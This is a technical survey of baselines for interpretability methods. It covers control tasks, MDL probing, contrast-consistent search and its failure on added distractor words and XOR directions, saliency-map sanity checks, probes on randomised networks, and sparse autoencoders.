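Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object that control tasks reward the wrong probes. The best possible solution to a control task is a lookup table that returns the tag a word had in training and guesses the most common tag for new words. A researcher who chooses probes for high selectivity therefore favours probes that memorise badly. But memorisation is part of knowing a language, since children have to learn words one by one. Control tasks also remove ambiguity by giving each word a single random tag, so "love" can be a noun or a verb but not both.

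Their alternative starts from information theory. Let H(T) be the uncertainty about a token's tag, in bits, and H(T | R) the uncertainty that remains once the activations R are known. The information that the activations carry about the tag is

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R).

A probe's average error, measured in bits, is at least H(T | R) in expectation. Subtracting that error from H(T) therefore gives a lower bound on the information R contains about T, and a probe with lower error gives a tighter bound. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should use the most accurate probe they can train, even if it memorises.

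For a baseline, they change the activations and leave the labels alone. A control function c replaces each token's vector with one that depends only on the word type. The gain is the information that the context adds:

gain = H(T | c(R)) − H(T | R).

In the four-word language, the word alone leaves one bit of uncertainty for the two tokens of "run" and none for the other four, or a third of a bit on average. The full sentence leaves none, so the gain is a third of a bit. For English text, the initial uncertainty was 3.61 bits. BERT's activations left 0.23 bits, and fastText, a set of fixed word vectors, left 0.39. The gain was 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the initial uncertainty. BERT improved on fastText in only five of eleven languages. Some estimated gains were negative. The true gain cannot be negative, and these estimates reflect how hard it is to train good probes on limited data.

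Pimentel and colleagues point out a problem with this approach. If a model gives every sentence different activations, a perfect probe can recover all the information in the sentence from them, but no more. The amount of information then depends on the language, not the model, so a network with random weights would contain just as much. Models differ in how easily a probe can extract the information, but Pimentel and colleagues leave measuring that to others.

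Whether memorisation should count against a probe depends on the claim. Knowing that "dog" is a noun is part of knowing parts of speech, so the objection to penalising memorisation has force for part-of-speech probes. But someone who says that a model represents honesty usually means more than that it can distinguish "lied" from "told". To test that claim, the researcher needs to discount the accuracy a probe can achieve from word identity. Control functions can also help with this, since the accuracy that remains after removing context resembles a baseline that uses word identity alone.

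### Random labels also depend on the model

Hewitt and Liang wrote that only the probe can learn a control task, which suggests that control accuracy measures the probe's capacity. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, tested this on GPT-2, a small transformer, and on a copy with randomly reset parameters. They used two ordinary probes and a prompting method, which trains 200 artificial tokens that are placed before the text to make the unchanged model produce the tag itself.

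| Method | Trained model, real tags | Trained model, random tags | Reset model, real tags | Reset model, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 89.6 | 48.8 | 38.8 | 35.8 |
| Multilayer probe | 94.0 | 69.6 | 47.9 | 45.7 |
| Prompting | 94.3 | 74.5 | 13.1 | 7.7 |

Every method became less accurate on random tags when the model was reset to random weights. A probe has to identify a word before it can look up the word's tag, and some activations make this easier than others. Prompting learned almost nothing on the reset model, so its high accuracy on random tags must have relied on the trained model. Judging by selectivity alone would have led to the wrong conclusion, that prompting did most of the learning on its own, because it was the least selective method on the trained model, at 19.8 points.

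The effect can also go the other way. When Hewitt and Liang put untrained layers on top of ELMo's word embeddings, the linear probe's accuracy on random tags was 75.7, higher than on either trained layer. The results probably differ because ELMo kept its trained embeddings and GPT-2 did not. Control accuracy therefore measures how well a particular probe can identify words from particular activations. It is still a useful baseline because a probe trained on real labels can use the same shortcut. But a paper that compares layers or models should report accuracy on both real and random labels, since selectivity alone doesn't show which one changed.

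### Counting the bits

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) also proposed a way to measure ease of extraction. In its setup, two people have the activations, but only one has the tags and must send them to the other in as few bits as possible. Without a probe, sending one of 45 equally likely tags takes log₂ 45, or about 5.5, bits. If both people have the same trained probe, sending a tag to which the probe assigns probability p takes only −log₂ p bits, which is 1 bit for p = 0.5 and 0.15 bits for p = 0.9. But the receiver has to obtain the probe somehow, and that takes bits too.

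One solution is the online code. The sender transmits the first 0.1% of the tags at full price, and both people train a probe on them. The sender uses this probe to encode the tags up to 0.2% of the data, both retrain on everything sent so far, and they continue in steps that roughly double each time. With K possible tags and portions that end at t₁, t₂, …, t_S, the total is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(tags from tᵢ + 1 to tᵢ₊₁),

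where pᵢ is the probe trained on the first tᵢ tags. If a few examples are enough to learn the rule, most of the tags are cheap to send. A second method, the variational code, includes the cost of sending the probe's weights and removes neurons that aren't worth their price. The two methods gave similar results on ELMo. The table shows the online code for about 950,000 tokens, with real tags first and random tags second.

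| Layer | Accuracy | Code length (thousand bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Word embeddings | 93.7 / 96.3 | 173 / 302 |
| First | 97.5 / 91.9 | 96 / 515 |
| Second | 97.3 / 89.4 | 115 / 717 |

On the word embeddings, the probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones, but encoding the random tags took nearly twice as many bits. On the first layer, encoding took about 0.10 bits per token for real tags and 0.54 for random ones. The variational code pruned a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 neurons to 55 and 35 neurons for the real tags, and to 272 and 260 for the random ones. Code length was also more stable across the ten probe designs that Voita and Titov tried on the word embeddings. Ranking the two tasks by accuracy gave the wrong order for eight of the designs, while ranking them by code length never did.

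A short code means a simple rule connects the activations to the labels, but that rule may still depend on wording. If every dishonest prompt contained "lied", a probe would need to learn only that word, and the code would be very short. Code length penalises a shortcut that requires thousands of separate associations, as random tags do, but not one that requires only a single association.

### Shortcuts other than the word

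Recent studies apply the same idea to other shortcuts. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, examined models that write out reasoning steps before answering. They took the model's internal state at each token of the reasoning and inserted it into a second run, where the model had to answer the same question immediately. They labelled the state "recovering" if this answer was correct and "failed" otherwise. They then trained a linear probe to predict the label from the state.

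States early in the reasoning recover the answer more often than later ones, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position. Two controls address this. The first gives all states at a given position the same random label, just as Hewitt and Liang's task gives all tokens of a word the same label. The second shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate but removes any other link between labels and states. Scores are averages over 25 tasks, and 0.5 is again chance level.

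| Labels | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| One random label per position | 0.615 | 0.599 |
| Real labels shuffled within positions | 0.552 | 0.532 |

Selectivity against the within-position shuffle averaged 0.284 for Llama and 0.263 for Qwen, and was positive for all 50 probes. Position therefore accounts for only a small part of the probes' success. The weakest probe was Qwen's on causal judgement questions, which scored 0.524 with a selectivity of 0.042.

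The shuffle doesn't rule out another shortcut. It exchanges labels between questions, and questions differ in how often their states recover. For 350 of the 9,120 questions, none of Llama's states recovered. A probe that recognised easy questions would beat this control even if it couldn't tell a good state from a bad one within the same chain of reasoning. Shuffling labels among the states of a single question would test for this shortcut.

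Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, makes control labels by shuffling whole label sequences between inputs. In one task, a small model reads a string of brackets and tracks the depth, which is the number of brackets currently open. The depth changes by one at each step and stays low enough for every bracket to be closed before the end, so the labels depend on position and on one another. Giving each string the complete label sequence of another string preserves both kinds of dependence. There are 11 possible depths, so a uniform guess would be right 9% of the time, but the best guess from position alone is right 24.2% of the time. Probes trained on the shuffled labels scored between 24.1% and 24.4%, and probes trained on the real labels reached 100%.

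Jiang notes that even a perfect score here could have a simple explanation, because depth is just the number of opening brackets minus the number of closing ones. For a stricter test, Jiang probed for the type of the most recent bracket still open, which is the top of the stack. A classifier that saw only bracket counts scored 75.5%. Jiang then built a test set matched on all the counts and on the last four tokens, which brought that classifier down to exactly 50%. On this set, a probe on the third layer of a transformer trained to predict bracket type scored 96.1%, compared with 54.3% for a transformer trained to predict depth. Matched test items make the shortcut useless, instead of measuring how much it could contribute, as random labels do.

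### Which examples should share a label

In each of these designs, the random labels keep the structure that a probe could exploit but remove the link to the concept. The structure that needs to be kept can vary even within one study. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) assign random labels to single words when they probe for parts of speech. When they probe for how probable a word is after the one or two words before it, they assign random values to whole pairs or triples of words, because a probe could memorise those.

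| Probe | Shortcut | What the random labels preserve |
|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Word identity | One tag for all tokens of a word |
| Probability of a word after the previous one | Word pair | One value for all occurrences of a pair |
| Recovering state | Position | Success rate at each position |
| Open brackets | Position and continuity | Whole label sequences |
| Honesty (invented) | Verb | One label for all sentences with a verb |

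Suppose a researcher writes 1,000 sentences using ten verbs, five honest, such as "admitted", and five dishonest, such as "lied". Shuffling the labels sentence by sentence will reduce the probe's accuracy to about 50% on new sentences. If each verb instead gets one random label, a probe could score 100% just by recognising the verbs. A high score on this control would show that the real probe could have succeeded by recognising verbs, but wouldn't prove that it did.

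Another option is to test the probe on verbs absent from its training set. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) takes this approach with words for a letter-counting probe, and argues that control tasks are then unnecessary because memorised words can't help. This rules out exact memorisation, but a probe might still carry a verb-based rule over to a new verb, since "deceived" probably has similar activations to "lied".

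Keeping labels constant for each verb also reduces the number of independent examples from 1,000 to ten. Suppose the researcher holds out verbs in turn and compares the real division into honest and dishonest verbs with other ways of dividing them five and five. There are 252 divisions if the two labels count as distinct, including the real one and the same division with the labels swapped, which a probe learns equally well. The smallest possible p-value is therefore 2/252, or 0.008. With four verbs it would be 2/6, or 0.33, no matter how many sentences the researcher wrote.

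## Truth probes that find an irrelevant word

Control tasks give a probe meaningless labels to see whether it can learn them. Contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method for finding what a model represents as true, uses no labels, so the activations determine what it finds. When researchers attached a random word to every prompt, CCS often found that word instead of the truth.

### How contrast-consistent search works

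In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) wanted to answer questions from a model's activations even when its output is false and people cannot check it. Human labels don't help in that situation, so the researchers relied on the logical fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true.

The method turns each yes-no question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" (x⁺) and "Are cats mammals? No" (x⁻). For film reviews, the two endings are "positive" and "negative". One text is true and the other is false, but they also end in different words. To remove the second difference, the researcher normalises the activations by subtracting the average activation of all "yes" texts from that of each "yes" text, and doing the same for the "no" texts.

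A linear probe then converts each normalised activation φ̃(x) into a number between 0 and 1,

p(x) = σ(θ·φ̃(x) + b),

where σ squeezes any number into that range. Training adjusts θ and b to minimise the sum of two losses, averaged over all pairs:

consistency = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]²

confidence = min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The consistency loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve this by always giving 0.5, so the confidence loss is also needed. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 have a consistency loss of 0.01 and a confidence loss of 0.04, or 0.05 in total, while two probabilities of 0.5 have a total loss of 0.25. The probe's final answer is the average of p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻), which is 0.85 for the first pair. The losses don't determine whether a high value means "yes" or "no", so Burns and colleagues used whichever reading gave the higher accuracy.

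Across ten datasets and five models, CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly. The models' own answers, adjusted for bias towards one option, were correct 67.2% of the time, and a probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. Burns and colleagues also started prompts with questions that had been answered wrongly. This lowered the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the accuracy of CCS on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%.

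### Banana and Shed

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, object that truth is not the only thing with this kind of consistency. Take any yes-no property h of a question, such as whether it has an even number of letters, and a probe with p(x⁺) = h(q) and p(x⁻) = 1 − h(q). The two values add up to 1 and the smaller one is 0, so both losses are zero, the best possible result. The probe's final answer is simply h(q). Farquhar and colleagues also prove that for any probe, however confident, there is another with exactly the same loss that sorts the questions in any other way one chooses. (This second proof uses a slightly corrected confidence loss.)

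The proofs show only that such probes exist. A linear probe cannot express all of them, and which one it learns depends on how the activations are arranged. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran an experiment in which they added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the other half, using the same word for both texts in a pair. They tested Chinchilla (70 billion parameters), T5 (11 billion) and a version of T5 trained to follow instructions. The tasks were to judge the sentiment of film reviews (IMDb), answer questions about a passage (BoolQ) and identify the topic of a text (DBpedia).

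They compared CCS with two simpler methods that ignore consistency. Both use the difference between the two activations in each pair. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which these differences vary most, and k-means sorts them into two clusters. They ran each method with 50 random seeds.

With Chinchilla, all three methods accurately identified the sentiment of ordinary film reviews. When the words were added, sentiment accuracy fell to chance (50%). PCA and k-means separated Banana from Shed instead. CCS results varied with the probe's random starting values, and a substantial number of its probes separated the two words with 100% accuracy.

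The probes did not always find the added word. On DBpedia, the correct answer remained the most prominent feature of Chinchilla's activations, so PCA and k-means still found it, while CCS sometimes found the answer and sometimes the word. The instruction-trained T5 was generally less affected by the word. Chinchilla's activations also seem to have kept the information about sentiment. A probe trained with labels still did well, but this is weak evidence because Farquhar and colleagues measured its accuracy on its own training data. A plot of the activations is better evidence, because the reviews still separate by sentiment, though less prominently than by word.

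In a more realistic version, each prompt included a randomly chosen opinion from a character called Alice: "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative". The methods then mostly predicted Alice's opinion instead of the sentiment, though the instruction-trained T5 needed five repetitions of the opinion to show a similar effect. Farquhar and colleagues caution that the probes may just detect whether the last word matches the one attributed to Alice, rather than track an opinion. A study of values could run into the same problem if its texts mention what a character considers wrong.

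Real datasets also contain unplanned contrasts. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, ran CCS on Llama 2 7B with nine datasets. Its accuracy was 99% on statements about cities but only 48% to 59% on COPA, where the task is to choose the more plausible cause or effect of an event. They then ranked directions in the model's activations by how consistently the two texts of a pair fall on opposite sides, relative to how much the activations vary along that direction. On COPA, the top direction reflected whether an answer described something pleasant or unpleasant, and the second predicted the correct answer with 70% accuracy.

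One direction clearly stood out in this ranking where CCS was reliable, while several had similar strength where it was unreliable. Researchers can compute the ranking without labels and use it to detect that a dataset contains more than one contrast, but they can't use it to identify which contrast is truth. Even a single strong direction could represent the word "Banana" rather than truth.

Schouten and Bloem also explain why CCS and PCA tend to agree. The confidence loss rewards extreme probabilities, which are easiest to reach along directions where the activations vary a lot, and PCA finds such directions. Farquhar and colleagues cite an earlier analysis that found PCA was 97% to 98% as effective as CCS in Burns and colleagues' experiments. The contrast pairs therefore seem to have contributed much more to the result than the consistency loss.

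### The exclusive-or of two features

The researcher Sam Marks raised a puzzle in the comments on *Discussion*, Farquhar and colleagues' post about their results. A probe that detects "Banana" gives both texts of a pair the same value, because both end in the same word. Its consistency loss is then 1, the worst possible, so CCS should avoid it.

Rohin Shah, one of the paper's authors, replied that the probe had learned an exclusive-or (XOR), which holds when exactly one of two features is present. The table shows the XOR for prompts that end in "True" or "False" followed by the added word.

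| End of prompt | Contains "true" | Contains "banana" | Exactly one of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| True. Banana | yes | yes | no |
| False. Banana | no | yes | yes |
| True. Shed | yes | no | yes |
| False. Shed | no | no | no |

Within each pair, the last column changes between "True" and "False", as the consistency loss requires. A probe for this column labels every Banana question "false" and every Shed question "true", so its labels depend only on the word. Normalisation doesn't remove the XOR, because the XOR holds for half of the "True" texts and half of the "False" texts, so its average is the same in both groups.

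A truth probe also has to combine two features in this way, because a text that labels a film review "positive" or "negative" is true if the label matches the review. This makes the method hard to repair. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposes sorting the activations into clusters and normalising each cluster separately. This should remove the unwanted XOR if the clusters correspond to Banana and Shed, but it should remove the truth feature if they correspond to positive and negative reviews.

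A linear probe cannot compute an XOR from the two features alone. Suppose it adds u for "true", v for "banana" and a constant c, and outputs "yes" if the total is positive. The two cases with exactly one feature should give "yes", so u + c and v + c must be positive, and so must their sum, u + v + 2c. The cases with both features or neither should give "no", so u + v + c and c must be negative, which makes the same sum negative, a contradiction. A linear probe can therefore succeed only if the activations also vary along another direction that reflects the XOR.

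Marks (2024) doubted that models would contain directions for XORs of unrelated features, and tested this in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?* on LLaMA 2 13B with statements such as "Alice: The city of Oslo is not in Venezuela." Half of the statements began with "Alice" and half with "Bob", and half contained "not". The model has no obvious use for the XOR of "Alice" and "not", yet a linear probe classified it with perfect or nearly perfect accuracy. A probe did as well on the XOR of "true" and "banana" when these words followed randomly generated text.

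Marks then shuffled the model's weights. Probes could still decode "Alice" and "not", but the probe for their XOR no longer exceeded 75% accuracy, which a linear probe can reach without an XOR direction by getting three of the four combinations right. Training had therefore produced the XOR direction. So a contrast can pass the randomised-network null and still correspond to no useful concept.

The finding may not hold for every model or pair of features. A commenter on Marks's post tried another model, combining "Alice" with the sentiment of product reviews. Probes for the separate features exceeded 90% accuracy, but the XOR probe reached at most 75%. It is also unclear why models contain XOR directions. One suggestion is that a model processes each feature slightly differently when the other is present, for instance because the same attention heads carry both. A probe could then detect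 this small but systematic difference.

### Why this does not ruin every probe

If models represent XORs of arbitrary features, then probes can decode many arbitrary contrasts. For example, one group could contain Alice's statements without "not" and Bob's statements with "not", and a second group could contain all the others. This division is meaningless, but a probe would separate the groups almost perfectly, even on new sentences. Twenty features have 190 pairwise XORs, and more than a million XORs if any number of features can be combined.

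XOR directions could also make a probe fail when something irrelevant changes. Suppose a researcher trains an honesty probe only on sentences about money. None of these sentences is about a parcel, so "honest" and the XOR of "honest" and "about a parcel" always have the same value. On sentences about parcels, they always have opposite values. If both directions were equally strong, the probe would weight them equally, and on sentences about parcels they would cancel out, so the probe would do no better than chance.

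Probes usually do better than this. In Marks's data, a truth probe trained on Alice's statements also worked on Bob's. Shah's explanation is that XOR directions tend to be weaker than those of the basic features. If honesty moves the activations by ±1 along one direction and the XOR moves them by ±k along a separate one, a probe trained on money weights the two directions in the ratio 1 to k. It then scores ±(1 + k²) on money and ±(1 − k²) on parcels. At k = 1, the parcel scores are zero. At k = 0.5, the score shrinks from 1.25 on money to 0.75 on parcels but keeps the right sign, so the probe still works if there isn't too much noise.

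Some evidence supports this explanation. When Marks ranked directions by how much the activations varied along them, "not" appeared on the first and "Alice" on the third, while their XOR only became visible from about the sixth. *Compressed Computation* (2025) studies a toy network in which both a basic feature and an XOR are decodable. Reading out the XOR takes weights about 2.4 times as large overall, so a probe trained with a penalty on large weights would favour the basic feature. CCS is less protected against finding XORs, because normalisation removes the strong direction for "true" but leaves its XORs in place. Shah guessed that in nearly all of the experiments, CCS without normalisation would just detect whether the text ends in "true".

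Another remedy is to use labels and varied data. If half of the honest sentences and half of the dishonest ones are about parcels, the XOR is right only half the time, so a supervised probe gains nothing from it. Shah favours using labelled contrast pairs in this way. Marks objects that nobody can vary every feature a model represents, let alone every combination. Varied data therefore protects against the distractors a researcher thinks of, but they have to hope that the XOR directions for the rest are weak.

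In *Discussion*, Farquhar and colleagues were over 95% confident that CCS is unlikely to be directly helpful for aligning AI systems, and 70% confident of the same for unsupervised methods based on consistency in general. Researchers still use CCS as a baseline. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) reports that CCS reached accuracies of 67%, 63% and 53% on three benchmarks, while a newer method without labels reached 77%, 91% and 68%. The CCS figures depend on labels because they are for the best layer and the better of the two ways to read its score. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for detecting false answers, also uses labels to decide which end of the CCS score means "false".

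### Negation, noise and paraphrase

Negation involves an XOR that is useful for a model to compute, since whether "Oslo is not in Venezuela" is true depends on both the underlying claim and the word "not". The truth of a statement matches that of its underlying claim when there is no "not" and is the opposite when there is, so a probe trained only on statements without "not" cannot distinguish the two. Schouten and Bloem found separate directions in Llama 2 7B for the truth of the statement, the truth of the underlying claim and the presence of a negation. In Marks's experiments, transfer from plain to negated statements was worse than transfer from Alice to Bob. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) hypothesizes that success at this kind of transfer depends more on the language model than on the type of probe.

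A probe may fail on altered text because it learned the wrong direction, or because the model no longer separates true from false statements in that text. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested the second possibility by training new probes on each altered version of the text. The study used four datasets and ten models with up to 70 billion parameters. The alterations included typos, stray punctuation, negation, unusual word order and translation into French and Spanish.

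With Llama 3.1 8B, the new probes did as well on negated statements as on the originals, at least when the probes were small neural networks. The information they needed was still in the model, so the earlier failures were probably due to the direction the probes had learned. Other changes to the text lowered scores more. On simple true-or-false statements, the probes scored at least 0.96 on the original text (0.5 is chance), but their scores fell as typos and changes to punctuation and word order made the text harder for the model to predict. Translation also lowered the scores, even though it did not make the text measurably harder to predict.

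Haller and colleagues conclude that models' knowledge depends on a statement's superficial resemblance to their training text. That may be too strong. Heavy typos can destroy the names and dates that determine whether a statement is true, and machine translation can introduce errors, so we should expect some decline even from a model with robust knowledge. The size of the decline is also uncertain, because they report slopes of both −1.76 and −0.53 for what appears to be the same model, probe and dataset (MMLU, a collection of exam questions). They did not test paraphrases, because paraphrases are hard to generate automatically without changing the meaning.

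*Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) tested paraphrases with a fixed direction instead of retrained probes. The direction was meant to separate honest from dishonest activations in models fine-tuned on wrong answers. It scored at least 0.9997 in every model on the original questions, but only between 0.52 and 0.59 on paraphrased ones. Replacing individual words lowered the scores as much as translating the questions into another language and back. If wording were the only problem, we would expect heavier changes to lower the scores more, so something else that the three paraphrased sets have in common may also have contributed.

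*Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal, 2026) applies CCS to pairs of harmful and safe statements in 16 models with up to 9 billion parameters. In some pairs, the safe statement is the harmful one with "not" added. One of the paper's measures, the contradiction index, is high when the probe gives both statements a high probability when followed by "yes", or both a high probability when followed by "no". For example, if the two statements get probabilities of 0.85 and 0.88 with "yes", and 0.15 and 0.12 with "no", the index is 0.85 × 0.88 + 0.15 × 0.12, or 0.77.

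A control experiment replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". This should lower the scores of a probe that responds to the meaning of the negation, while a probe that only detects an extra word might score just as well. Scores fell in the models that had consistently separated harmful from safe statements, but not in the others. This suggests that the first group's results depended on "not" itself. The difference between the groups is less informative, because scores that were already poor had less room to fall.

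## Probes, saliency maps and sparse autoencoders on random networks

Random labels and added words change the data but not the network. The randomised-network null keeps the data but randomises some or all of the trained weights. The result often still holds, either because the method doesn't depend on what the network has learned or because the input already contains the answer.

### Saliency maps

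The test became well known through saliency maps, which mark the pixels of an image that matter most to a network's classification. The simplest kind shows the gradient, which measures how much the predicted class's score would change if each pixel changed slightly. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues compared maps from trained image classifiers with maps from the same classifiers after randomising the weights layer by layer, starting at the output. The gradient maps changed, but the maps from guided backpropagation, a popular variant that discards negative values on the way back through the network, stayed the same even when every layer was random. The guided backpropagation maps also looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple algorithm that uses no trained model.

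Some other methods multiply the gradient by the image. In pictures of handwritten digits, the background pixels are zero, so the product is zero there and the map shows the shape of the digit almost regardless of the gradient. In a photograph of a bird, the bird's outline remained visible after the weights in several blocks of layers were randomized. The signs of the map's values changed, but a viewer could easily miss this.

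Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that these tasks made the test unfair. Because a digit is the only object in its picture, a correct map for the trained network would show the digit, and so would the map for a random network that merely responds to ink. They therefore designed tasks in which the two maps should differ. In one, the network has to detect whether the bottom half of a digit is missing. In another, each image combines two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determines the label. On these tasks, guided backpropagation gave visibly different maps for trained and random networks, and in the paired photographs it highlighted the one that determined the label. The evidence is example images rather than similarity scores, but it is enough to show that the method's maps can depend on the model.

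On the original tasks, an untrained network with random weights produces the same map as the trained one, so the map is no evidence of what the trained network learned. This match doesn't discredit the method in general.

### Three probes against 100 random networks

Probes on language models raise the same issue. In three experiments, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* compares probes on trained models with probes on 100 randomised versions. The first experiment uses BERT and film reviews.

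The film-review experiment used 1,000 texts. For each layer of BERT, the researchers averaged the activations over the tokens in each text and trained a linear probe to predict whether the text was positive or negative. Probes on every layer of the trained model clearly beat guessing, but none differed significantly from probes on the random networks. At the usual 5% threshold, this means at least five of the 100 random networks did as well as the trained one at every layer.

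BERT may still have learned something about sentiment. The trained model's advantage grew towards the later layers, though it never became significant. The test may also have had little power, since BERT's layers have 768 coordinates and each probe had only 900 training texts, so a probe could easily fit noise.

In the second experiment, probes predicted the part of speech of each word in 500 sentences. They again beat a simple baseline, here always choosing the most common tag. Only the probes on the middle layers did significantly better than those on random networks, and by a much smaller margin. Earlier work had also found that the middle layers are best for this task, so this part of the usual account holds under the stricter comparison.

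To test whether language models represent space, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) trained probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from a model's activations on their names. The third experiment in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats this with Pythia-160m. This time the researchers randomised only the transformer layers and kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input. The probes are scored by R², the share of the variation in the coordinates that they account for, where 0 is no better than always guessing the average location and 1 is perfect.

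The embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45, which fell to about 0.38 after they passed through random layers. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and by the end of the model the gap was about 25 times the standard deviation among the random networks. The gap is therefore almost certainly real, but it could still be small, because the random networks may differ very little from one another. The baseline for a claim about the last layer of this model is 0.38 rather than zero.

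### Why the input carries so much

The embeddings explain most of these results, though they do so in two different ways.

In the film-review experiment, the embeddings were random too. Each word in the vocabulary had a random vector, but it was the same vector wherever the word occurred. If a probe with weights θ receives the average of the vectors e₁, …, e_T in a text, its output is

θ · (e₁ + … + e_T)/T = (θ·e₁ + … + θ·e_T)/T.

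The probe therefore gives each word its own score, θ·e, and averages the scores. Random vectors with 768 coordinates are nearly perpendicular, so the probe can give "awful" a low score without changing the score of "wonderful" much. This makes the probe a word-counting classifier, which works well on film reviews. Random layers disturb this only partly, because the original vectors remain part of the residual stream.

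The embeddings in the geography experiment were trained. Models tend to give similar vectors to words that occur in similar texts, as the names of two French cities often do, so a probe can place a city it wasn't trained on. The R² of 0.45 is thus a product of training. The experiment shows that most of what the probe finds is already in the embeddings, before the layers have combined any words, not that an untrained network contains a map of the world.

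Which weights to randomise depends on the claim. Suppose a probe separates sentences about lying from sentences about telling the truth. Randomising all the weights tests whether training contributed anything beyond which words appear. If the trained embeddings are kept and only the layers are randomised, the comparison tests whether the trained layers contributed anything beyond the learned similarity of words like "lied" and "deceived". This second test is stricter, and it is the relevant one for a claim that the model works out from context whether somebody is being honest.

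*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests adding a task that a linear probe cannot solve from the tokens. One example is the XOR of "Alice" and "not", which probes could no longer decode after Marks shuffled the model's weights. When a result depends on the words, a random network may be too weak a baseline. It compresses a vocabulary of tens of thousands of words into 768 noisy coordinates, so a classifier trained directly on the words will probably be a stronger baseline.

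### How a sparse autoencoder works

Sparse autoencoders add another trained network to the analysis, which can also be randomised. They are meant to replace units that respond to many unrelated things with features that each respond to one. They are based on the superposition hypothesis that a model represents more concepts than it has coordinates by giving each concept a direction and using only a few directions at a time.

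An SAE has two parts. The encoder takes the model's activations x at one token and calculates how active each feature is:

z = f(Wx + c).

Here W and c are learned, and f sets most of the values to zero. The decoder gives each feature j a direction dⱼ and adds up the active ones to reconstruct the original activations:

x̂ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m.

In the standard design, training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on total activity,

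|x − x̂|² + λ(z₁ + … + z_m).

For example, suppose x = (3, 4) and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The SAE can reconstruct x perfectly with activities of 3 and 4 on the first two features, or with an activity of 5 on the third alone. The penalty is 7λ in the first case and 5λ in the second, so training favours the single feature. Newer designs limit the number of active features more directly. TopK keeps the k most active features at each token, BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch of tokens, and JumpReLU uses learned activity thresholds.

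Training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) doesn't involve a list of concepts, so the features it learns may not match those the model uses. Researchers often judge an SAE by explained variance, the share of the variation in the activations that its reconstruction captures. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this measure on artificial activations built from known features. Each activation had 100 coordinates and was a sum of about 20 features from a list of 3,200. They gave the SAEs the correct dictionary size and number of active features.

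When all features were equally common, three of the four designs explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the features. BatchTopK, one of the three, found 3 out of 3,200. The fourth design, TopK, found 99.9%. A feature counted as found if the cosine similarity between its true direction and the learned direction was above 0.8 (1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones). When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK found 43% of the features and the others found 7% to 9%, mostly the most common ones. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well with the wrong features. Concepts that are rare in the training text, as some moral concepts may be, would be among the most likely to be missed.

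### SAEs trained on random transformers

Another common measure is automated interpretability. A language model reads texts on which a feature is active and writes a short description of what they have in common. A model then uses the description to predict where the feature is active in other texts, and the score measures how accurate those predictions are.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, asked whether a high score requires a trained model. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on several altered versions of those models.

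| Version | Layers | Vector for each token |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Random layers | Random | Trained |
| All random | Random | Random, but the same at every occurrence |
| Control | Trained | New random numbers at every occurrence |

They sampled 100 features from each SAE. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while those for the control were close to chance. On explained variance and other standard measures, the trained and random versions also tended to be closer to each other than either was to the control.

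The control is a weak baseline. It replaces every token with fresh noise, so its activations contain no information about the words in the text, and no description of the text could predict them. Any network that preserves the identity of its input tokens should score higher. The comparison across the four versions is still informative, because the random networks score high when they keep only token identity and lose the trained layers, while the control scores at chance even though it keeps those layers.

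This fits the main reply to the paper, that a feature that responds to a single token is easy to describe in any network. If a feature is active only on the word "file", the description "the word 'file'" predicts its activity almost perfectly. A random network gives each word a recognisable vector, so an SAE trained on it can learn many such features. Their high scores would be correct but would not be evidence of learned computation.

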